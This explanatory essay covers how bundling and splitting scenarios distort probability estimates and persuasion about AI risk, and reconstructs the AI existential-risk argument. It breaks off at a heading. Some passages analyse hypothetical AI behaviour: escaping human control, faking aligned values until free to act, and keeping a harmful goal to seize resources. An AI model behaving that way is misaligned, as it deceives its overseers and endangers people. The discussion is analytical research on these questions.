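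Fifty-two doctors read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, that he would leave but die within a year, that he would live for between one and ten years, or that he would live longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. In *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, Brenner and Koehler (1999) explain that such totals exceed 100% because a person judging one possibility lumps its rivals together as "not that one", which reduces their support. Stronger evidence can make this worse. In an earlier experiment they describe, people judged the guilt of five murder suspects, and the total exceeded 100% by more when the case against every suspect was stronger.

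The effect can be modest when people judge problems in their own line of work. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, showed a map to 32 men with experience of planning searches for missing people. A hunter had disappeared, and each man estimated the probabilities that he was inside the marked search area and that he had left it. Sixteen of them then considered five ways he could have left, and their average estimate that he had left rose from 19% to 22%. The other 16 considered five sections of the search area, and their average estimate that he had left fell from 16% to 14%. Only 11 of the 32 men raised their estimate for the possibility they had broken down into parts.

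### Examples that lower the estimate

Support theory implies that naming examples should raise an estimate or leave it unchanged. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found that naming an unlikely example lowers it. They told students about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, while others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions cover the same set of pets, since tarantulas and horses both count as pets here, but a child like Sarah is much more likely to hate tarantulas than horses.

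Across 162 students and several questions of this kind, the average estimate was 56.2 for the plain description. It was about the same, 57.3, with a typical example like the tarantulas, but fell to 44.6 with an untypical example like the horses.

The drop occurred only when the untypical example was part of what students were judging. Having horses in mind was not enough, since students who memorised a list of words that included the untypical example and then answered the plain question averaged 55.0. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people normally think of a category through its typical members, and that an untypical one brings in weak evidence. People may then average the evidence for the examples when they should add it, which resembles Carlson and Yates's account of disjunctions.

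*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) again found that listing typical examples of an event did not change probability estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. For example, participants gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease".

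Another group, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), found the same drop with a different task in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*. They asked 84 people to imagine a photograph that contained, for example, a table, and to estimate the chance that it also contained an object beginning with C. Estimates fell when the question mentioned a cow and a canoe, but rose, as support theory predicts, when it mentioned a chair and a curtain. The evidence on typical examples is therefore mixed. People who had seen the odd examples still gave lower estimates when they were later asked, without examples, about the chance of an object beginning with C or R.

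Examples may also lower an estimate if they are too similar. In one experiment in Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai's *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, participants considered a person who held every lottery ticket numbered from 51 to 100. They rated this person more likely to win "with ticket 57, 74, 89 or any other of their tickets" than "with ticket 70, 72, 74 or any other", though the chance is 50% either way. The difference was small, at 3.98 against 3.68 on a six-point scale, but a misunderstanding of what counts as a lottery ticket is unlikely to explain it.

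Extra detail can also make an event seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which this often happened, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. Redden and Frederick attribute the effect to the effort of processing a more complicated description, which people take as a sign that the event is improbable.

### Small numbers that hide a large total

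Splitting a risk into parts and putting a probability on each part can make the whole risk seem smaller. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group also read the names of seven kinds of flea that could transmit it. Another group read the names and the chance of catching the infection from each kind. These chances added up to 58%, and some were only 8%. Seeing the separate chances made the infection seem less likely, even though everyone had been told the total.

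In further experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor found that learning of an additional improbable cause could lower the risk people perceived even when that cause raised the true risk. The effect persisted when the researchers explained that the total risk was the sum of the parts. So if an analyst divides an 8% risk of catastrophe among eight mutually exclusive pathways at 1% each, readers may remember the risk as about 1%, even if the analyst also states the 8% total.

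### Bundling, splitting and AI

Bundling can make a probability estimate too high or too low, depending on how the events are bundled. People are likely to overestimate the probability of a chain of events in which each causes the next, especially if the chain explains why everyone involved acts as they do. They are likely to underestimate the probability that at least one of several separate dangers will occur if some of those dangers are outlandish. We therefore can't correct for bundling by always lowering the estimate or always raising it.

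The findings on untypical examples are harder to apply to AI. People know that canoes rarely appear in photographs of tables, but they may disagree about what a typical AI failure is. Amodei's AI that thinks it is playing a video game would probably seem an odd example to most people, so they might give a lower estimate for "AI might cause a disaster by mistaking the world for a video game, or in some other way" than for "AI might cause a disaster". A reader who had never considered the example and finds it ingenious might instead give the longer version the higher estimate. No one in these experiments had to judge an event with so little experience to draw on.

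Splitting an argument into its parts is the obvious remedy for bundling, but it brings a bias of its own. Suppose a pessimist lists ten ways in which AI could go badly and leaves "it goes well" as a single item, while an optimist lists ten ways in which it could go well and one in which it doesn't. Support theory predicts that they will reach different estimates even if they started with the same beliefs. Whichever of them is right, the possibilities on nobody's list will probably get too little weight, as "none of the above" did among the doctors. (Engineers have the same trouble with branches missing from their diagrams of how a system can fail.)

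Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to remove this bias, but they recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For AI, that would mean listing as many specific ways to reach good outcomes as bad ones before estimating the probability of either.

Asking for counts instead of percentages also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In response, 65% of the students gave the conjunction the higher figure. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made this error, and only 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. An assessor can put the shipping story in the same form. Out of 1,000 futures, in how many does an agent acquire an aim nobody intended? In how many of those does it also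 gain access nobody meant to give it? The second answer can't be larger than the first, and the mistake is much easier to see in this form.

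## What bundling does to persuasion and public concern

There is limited evidence that far-fetched scenarios discredit sound ones, though people who write about AI risk often warn that they do. On this view, a writer who adds a machine uprising to a case about cyberattacks will lose readers who would have accepted the case about cyberattacks alone.

### Nielsen's explanation

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks that some people dismiss existential risk from AI altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence hard to believe. Discussions of the risk usually concentrate on this scenario, in which an AI outperforms people at almost everything and escapes their control. Many people doubt it because they are used to technology that humans ultimately control.

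He considers this a mistake because the danger that worries him most does not require AI to escape anyone's control. A very capable system could help people discover a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity. One candidate is an engineered virus, which a doomsday cult could release with the help of an AI that did exactly what the cult asked.

The logic is sound, since misuse is a separate pathway. But Nielsen also claims that many people reject the whole subject for this reason, and he offers very little evidence for that. His one example is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who was irritated by the thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. One person's irritation doesn't show how common the reaction is, or what Pinker would have thought if he had heard only about misuse.

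Nielsen also thinks people dismiss the risk because the idea is strange, large-scale death is unpleasant to think about, few people have the expertise to judge the scenarios, and AI's benefits make optimism attractive. Someone who dismisses the risk for these reasons might dismiss the engineered virus too. Nielsen calls much of the writing on the subject "bombastic, overly speculative, or alarmist without being constructive", and Amodei similarly thinks the sensational warnings of 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable.

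Field's survey of AI experts gives some reason to doubt that people who reject one scenario automatically dismiss catastrophic risk altogether. In the survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, which would make a rogue superintelligence unlikely. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% must have agreed with both statements. Experts may separate the scenarios more easily than other people do, however.

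A proper test would give one group a sound argument about AI misuse, give another group the same argument plus a scenario about a rogue superintelligence, and compare how many people in each group accept the misuse argument. No one seems to have run this experiment, so the evidence has to come from similar studies.

Bundling a far-fetched scenario with sound claims could do different kinds of harm. Readers might find the sound claims less credible, believe them but pay them less attention, or believe everything and work on the wrong problem.

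### Weak arguments next to strong ones

Advertisements for prescription drugs in the United States have to list side effects, and the lists mix serious ones, such as stroke, with minor ones, such as dry mouth. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, investigated whether including the minor ones makes the serious ones seem less alarming. They ran six experiments with 3,059 participants. In one, half the participants heard a real 78-second antidepressant advertisement, and the other half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out three of the minor side effects. Those who heard the full advertisement rated the drug's side effects as less severe, although they had heard about every serious one and remembered more of them.

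The same thing happened with printed advertisements for other drugs. The average difference across the experiments was small but fairly consistent, at 0.285 standard deviations. Sivanathan and Kakkar call this argument dilution. It may affect decisions less than judgements of severity, because in three of the experiments they found no significant direct effect on how attractive people found the drug.

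In four experiments reported in *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024), some participants read one strong argument for a proposal and others read the same argument after three or four weaker ones. The table gives the average results on scales from 1 to 5.

| Proposal | Strength of the added arguments | Support with the strong argument alone | Support with the others added |
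|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.21 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway | 2.82 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 2.27 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Annual health check, weak additions | 1.58 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Annual health check, moderate additions | 3.35 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

In the first test, about a cultural centre, the extra arguments increased support. Obermaier and Koch had meant them to be weak (the hall would be brighter, and the broken terrace tiles would be replaced), but participants rated them as middling. In the tests about a railway and a swimming pool, the added arguments were clearly weaker and reduced support.

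Obermaier and Koch then tested this explanation with the health check, using arguments that other people had already rated. The strong argument was that a check-up can detect heart disease early. Support fell when the advertisement also promised a free video about cholesterol, a glimpse of hospital life and a break from routine. It rose when the advertisement instead added dietary advice, an analysis of stress and long-term savings for the health system.

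The health-check groups had only 36 to 45 people each, the weaker arguments always came before the strong one, and few participants had much at stake. A more basic difficulty in applying these results to AI is that the weak arguments, such as the hospital giving away a video, were trivial but not hard to believe. A rogue superintelligence would matter enormously if it happened, but many people don't expect it to. It's a guess that a claim people find hard to believe affects the arguments around it in the same way as a trivial one.

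### Adding, averaging and judging by the strongest

Suppose a reader gives one argument 8 points for strength and then meets another worth 2. There are three simple ways to combine them:

- **Adding** gives 10, so any extra argument in favour helps.
- **Averaging** gives 5, so an extra argument hurts if it is weaker than the average so far.
- **Judging by the strongest** leaves the score at 8, so the extra argument makes no difference.

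Sivanathan and Kakkar favour averaging as the explanation for the dilution, and Carlson and Yates use it to explain people's errors about the probability of "A or B". But people don't have to average. The dilution disappeared when Sivanathan and Kakkar printed the serious side effects in larger, bold red type.

Schulz's *Does less persuade more?* reports a similar result from an experiment with 279 people. Adding four weak arguments made a strong one less persuasive, as averaging predicts, but not when the instructions and layout focused attention on the strongest argument. A writer who has to mention a remote possibility may therefore be able to limit this effect by making clear which claims the argument depends on.

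None of the three rules fits all of Obermaier and Koch's results. Adding can't explain why the free video hurt. A plain average can't explain why the dietary advice and the other moderate arguments helped, since people had rated them well below the strong argument. And if people had judged by the strongest argument, nothing would have changed. In all five comparisons, additions rated above the middle of the scale helped and additions rated below it hurt. Participants may have been adding up the arguments but counting the feeble ones as points *against* the proposal. (Five comparisons are too few to be sure of this.)

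There can be good reasons to count a weak argument for a claim as a point against it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) suggest one in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. If you expect a speaker to offer their best evidence and they offer something feeble, you may conclude that they have nothing better. This explanation is incomplete when the speaker also gives a strong argument, as Obermaier and Koch's speaker did. A forum post called *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* adds that a really unreasonable argument is evidence of poor judgement, so the same person's best argument is more likely to have a flaw that you haven't noticed.

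This second reason applies well to AI risk, where most readers can't check the technical claims. Someone who knows no biology has to rely partly on a writer's judgement about engineered viruses. If the writer also insists on a scenario the reader can see is absurd, the reader can reasonably trust the claim about viruses less. The reader would have no such reason to doubt a virologist who made the claim on its own.

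The number of arguments may itself have mixed effects. According to *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), giving many arguments makes the author seem more expert but also more intent on persuading people. An article from the Rotman School of Management suggests that such effects can cancel out.

### How people respond to warnings about AI

The preprint *When Less is More* comes closest to testing the common claim directly, because its experiments covered arguments about AI regulation as well as legal reasoning. In the first study, people found a strong argument less persuasive when a weak one accompanied it. The second study did not replicate this result. In the third, a weak argument reduced persuasion when it went against people's initial position.

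If the third result holds up, far-fetched scenarios would mainly put off people who were already sceptical. A worried writer would find this damage hard to notice, since their friends and regular readers probably share the worry. But with one failed replication out of three studies, this is only a possibility.

Other experiments show that alarming material about AI can change people's minds, at least briefly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, they also gave 97 people a packet called "Doomsday", which contained excerpts about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence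 in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the result for loss of human control was inconclusive.

So a packet that mixed extreme dangers with other harms did not lead these readers to dismiss the whole subject. However, Hou and colleagues compared the same people before and after reading, without a group that read a milder version, which might have persuaded people more.

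The same problem affects a study of a much bolder message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from broad ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times.

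Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. But Soares was the speaker and had co-written both the book and the study. There was also no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title. People who found the title ridiculous, the group Nielsen is worried about, had probably stayed away.

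The only direct evidence for lost credibility is one preprint with mixed results. The drug advertisements and the swimming pool make the effect plausible, but we can't use them to estimate its size for AI.

### Competition for attention

A second complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

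The direct evidence mostly goes against the complaint. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. All participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

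In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the increase for immediate harms was smaller and could have been due to chance. Throughout, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

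In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction from immediate harms.

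However, their experiments measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, and years of coverage might affect people differently. Participants could also express concern about every risk, whereas a newspaper has limited space to cover them. And because each group read only one kind of headline, the results don't show what happens when the same article discusses both extinction and bias.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and had to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. The researchers all work in advocacy and communication, at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public.

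A message can come last in this kind of contest even if everybody believes it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which suggests that disbelief isn't the main obstacle. Their results are a reason to lead with jobs when asking people to sign a petition, but the researchers didn't test whether also mentioning extinction makes a message about jobs less effective.

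Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, so the scale of a disaster can't be the only thing that puts people off. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world security at the time helped the weapons messages. Wording also matters because each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

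### Working on the wrong problem

An unlikely scenario may lead people who take it seriously to make poor choices, even if the writer loses neither credibility nor attention by including it. Nielsen thinks this has already happened. People who fear a rogue superintelligence often go into alignment research, which makes AI systems more obedient and therefore easier to sell. His example is training based on human feedback, which made ChatGPT much more polite. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race towards more powerful systems. In his view, that race brings recipes for ruin closer, and obedient systems don't protect against people who want to use those recipes.

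This argument depends on the disputed judgement that alignment research speeds up the danger more than it reduces it. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if a single AI system ends up dominating the world, whether it is aligned matters more than anything else. Nielsen replied that alignment is a subsidiary goal that companies will pay for anyway, so other work needs people more. The experiments on persuasion don't settle this disagreement.

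Critics of existential-risk talk worry instead that governments will neglect present harms and let technology executives dominate policy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a wider range of risks strengthens the case for regulating AI now, and that regulation aimed at present harms may also reduce existential risk. Both arguments are about what governments are likely to do. Hoes and Gilardi's results can't settle them, because someone can be very worried about biased algorithms and still vote to spend money on something else. Direct evidence would have to come from budgets, hiring and legislation.

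Campaigners may even gain by presenting different dangers together. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that air quality, biodiversity and energy security were once separate issues that eventually became a lasting political programme called "the environment". People who disagree about which AI disaster is likely could similarly support the same safety tests and independent audits. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this might not work. A campaign about children and chatbots could end with an age limit, which would not stop a cult from making a virus.

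## Splitting the argument into claims and outcomes

People rarely set out an argument about AI risk one claim at a time, so an assessor has to find the claims before judging them. This procedure works for alarming and reassuring arguments alike:

1. Write down the conclusion, with its outcome and a date.
2. List the premises that the author states.
3. Add the premises that the conclusion needs but the author leaves out.
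4. Label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.
5. Check that every important word keeps one meaning throughout.
6. Take the claims in pairs, and ask whether someone could believe one without the other.

Suppose somebody argues, "Companies are giving AI agents more freedom, and nobody knows how to make sure these agents want what we want. So AI is going to destroy us."

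"Destroy us" could mean extinction, collapse or a permanent loss of control, and "is going to" could mean next year or in five centuries. When pressed, the speaker settles on human extinction by 2100. The two stated premises are factual claims, one about what companies do and the other about what researchers know. Both could be true without anyone dying. To get to extinction by 2100, the speaker also needs something like this:

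- AI agents will become able to overpower humanity before 2100 (a forecast).
- If developers can't make sure what an agent wants, it will probably end up with aims that conflict with human survival (a causal claim).
- Nobody will notice and correct the problem in time (a forecast).

The stated premises are the easiest to check, but most of the doubt lies in the ones the speaker left out.

### The outcome and the date

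Changing the outcome or date being forecast can make a huge disagreement look small. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were sceptics: nine "superforecasters", who are generalists with unusual skill at forecasting, and two experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

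The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

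| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of them in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because each is the median answer to a separate question.)

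The concerned group's forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, although the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to 27. The groups came close on both measures only when the period was extended to 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about *when* things would go badly wrong.

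However, the wider question also covers several outcomes, so people can agree on the total probability while expecting different disasters. The two groups had different outcomes in mind. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI.

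The strict question also left out permanent disempowerment. A participant who expected people to live on, numerous and comfortable but powerless, had to count that future as no catastrophe. The groups were far apart here too. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. (Some participants did not think this would necessarily be bad.)

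The Forecasting Research Institute's newer report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, shows the same sensitivity to wording within a single group of experts. It covers a survey from May and June 2026, with a different panel and different questions. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figure by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. With rapid progress, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. A journalist could truthfully report the experts' estimate of the risk of an AI disaster as 62% or 1%, depending on which question they cited.

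The forecasters' records don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed an earlier tournament, from 2022, after 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. But across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-term accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk.

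### Unstated premises and the five labels

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to carry out much of the splitting procedure on a large scale. They covered almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Its guests, who include technologists and scientists, talk for two or three hours at a time.

First, the models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then separately identified the guest's conclusions in each summary, the premises behind them and the links between the premises. They also added premises that the guest needed but had not stated, assuming the guest meant to be coherent. A third model compared the two versions with the summary and made the final decision, and an ordinary computer program checked that the result was well formed.

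For example, Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI, because doing so would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added the premise that no one has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Without that premise, the comparison doesn't show that the task is impossible.

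The models gave every premise one of five labels. The table shows an example of each and what might help when people disagree about a premise of that kind.

| Label | Example from the podcast | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. | Collecting data |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually. | Waiting for evidence to build up |
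| Causal claim | Personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages, as spam filters do. | Research and experiments |
| Definition | Controlling superintelligence for ever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine. | Agreeing on what the words mean |
| Value judgement | Real human contact is better than contact with an AI. | Negotiating or reframing the question |

The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and 76.0% of them rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left 32% of their causal claims, 40% of their definitions and 43% of their value judgements unstated, so an assessor should look for these three kinds of premise first.

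The 76% is a rough figure because the models extracted premises from summaries, so a premise that a guest stated would look unstated if the summary had dropped it. Two doctoral students read 30 of the summaries, extracted the arguments themselves and then judged the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, which is good evidence that the models extracted arguments accurately from the summaries. However, the students didn't check the summaries against the interviews.

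Koçak and colleagues then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including those of guests who had never met. They looked for root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the same two people. In the average pair, 40% of root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about value judgements, although facts made up 39% of the premises. So optimists and pessimists on this podcast mostly agree that extinction would be terrible and on what AI can do now, but disagree about what will happen next and why.

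In the debate about AI and human relationships, by contrast, value judgements made up a third of the disagreements, because guests differed over whether an artificial companion could provide the kind of connection that matters. This part of the sample was small, though, so the higher share could be due to chance.

All of this evidence comes from one podcast with one host, and many of the guests build or study technology for a living, so they may share values that the wider public does not. Koçak and colleagues also analysed only what people said, which may differ from their real reasons, and did not judge whether any premise was true. The 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk came from fewer than 200 conclusions, so they are weaker evidence than 9,182 independent pairs would be.

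Still, the adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their two groups disagreed about forecasts and causal claims: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

They also found that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. This is a disagreement about what counts as good evidence, which the five labels don't capture well. Koçak and colleagues acknowledged this gap and filed such cases under value judgements. An assessor who finds such a disagreement should note it separately, because more evidence of the kind that one side distrusts won't settle it.

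### Premises that hide a question of degree

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, did by hand what Koçak and colleagues did by machine, and went on to criticise the result. Her outline of the usual case has three premises:

- If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
- If these systems are goal-directed, the futures they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
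- If most of them have such bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it.

The outline gives no date, and "bad" could cover anything from extinction to a comfortable loss of control. Each premise also begins with "if", so concluding that the future *will* be bad requires a forecast that people will build superhuman AI. Even with these gaps filled, the truth of two of the premises depends on an amount that nobody has specified.

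Goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat pursues a goal in a very weak sense. At the other extreme is a system that would buy up mines and influence your culture to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace accepts that there are pressures towards goal-directed AI, such as companies wanting systems that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it. But these pressures are finite, and the argument for catastrophe doesn't establish how strong they are or how much goal-directedness a catastrophe requires. An AI might plan a supermarket's strategy extremely well without ever considering whether seizing the world's resources would improve profits.

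Grace also points out that a system that pursued its goal ruthlessly would be a bad product if the goal were even slightly wrong, so buyers might prefer something milder. In one of her possible futures, customers mostly want systems that simply turn an input into an output. That future already looks dated, since companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. This shows demand for more goal-directedness than a chatbot has, but not how much more or whether that amount is dangerous.

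The other unspecified amount is the distance between an AI's values and ours. Even if nobody can align an AI perfectly, developers may be able to get close enough. People's values differ from one another's too, and we don't usually think that a future shaped by somebody else's values would be worthless. But no one knows how close an AI's values need to be.

Pessimists reply that human value is fragile. If you left boredom out of an AI's picture of what people want, it might fill the universe with endless repetitions of one pleasant moment. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Children forget the nose when they draw from memory, but an AI trained on photographs of faces almost never does. Similarly, someone writing down human values by hand might leave out boredom, but training on many examples may produce much smaller errors.

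Grace acknowledges a weak point in the comparison. Training might produce a system that pretends to have the right values until it is free to act on its own, and its real values could be almost anything. There is no reason to expect this of a face generator. So the answer depends partly on how likely training is to produce such a system, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

We can make both questions explicit by rewriting the premises. "AI will be goal-directed" becomes "AI will be goal-directed enough to seize power". "AI won't share our values" becomes "AI's values will differ from ours enough to make the future worthless". The conclusion requires these stronger versions, which are harder to accept at a glance. Words such as "powerful", "autonomous", "safe" and "under control" often need to be made specific in the same way. Anyone who reassures us that companies will keep AI under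 control, for example, has to say how much control is enough to prevent the outcome in question.

### When a word changes its meaning

An argument can also fail because a word means one thing in one premise and something else in the next. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, believe this happens in the classic argument for existential risk, which they reconstruct from two premises:

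- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.)

These premises seem to imply that superintelligent AI could have goals that are deadly to us, and that we couldn't stop it. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one has.

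Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, and an AI with all our abilities should be able to do so too. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A program can play Go better than any human and still be no threat, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and realise, say, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

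Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but thinks it would rarely change them. Imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. Protecting ecosystems would produce fewer, so it keeps its old goal. (It might switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did.)

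Häggström adds that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent being, for example, is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. An AI that cares only about Go could understand the thought that killing everyone is bad and still reject it, because the killing is neither good nor bad by its own standard. He leaves partly open whether objective moral truths exist that might move any sufficiently intelligent being.

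This is a good reply if the AI has a single final goal and judges everything by it. It is less decisive for the looser kind of system that Grace describes, which pushes towards certain results without measuring every choice against one standard. Such a system might change its aims in ways that are hard to predict. Still, looking for the shift of meaning has revealed an unstated premise in the classic argument, that an AI able to reflect on its goals would not exchange them for ones that are safe for us. Häggström argues for that premise, which an assessor can now judge separately.

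Müller and Cannon think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They do not conclude that AI is safe, and they warn that they may be wrong about the classic argument.

The word "can" in the second premise is also easy to misread. The premise that any level of intelligence *can* go with any goals shows only that hostile superintelligence is possible. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls this claim a motte, an easily defended claim that stands in for a stronger one, and criticizes the "switcheroo" that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

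Grace finds a similar problem with "superhuman", which in her outline means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. To overpower humanity, however, an AI has to beat a whole society, with its accumulated knowledge, tools and ability to cooperate. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. An AI slightly cleverer than von Neumann would not have made the work quick either. A large number of such AIs working together might have, but then the argument needs a premise about how many there are and whether they cooperate.

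A quick way to catch shifts in a word's meaning is to replace the word with its definition wherever it appears. If no single definition makes every premise plausible, the argument has a gap.

### Could someone believe one without the other?

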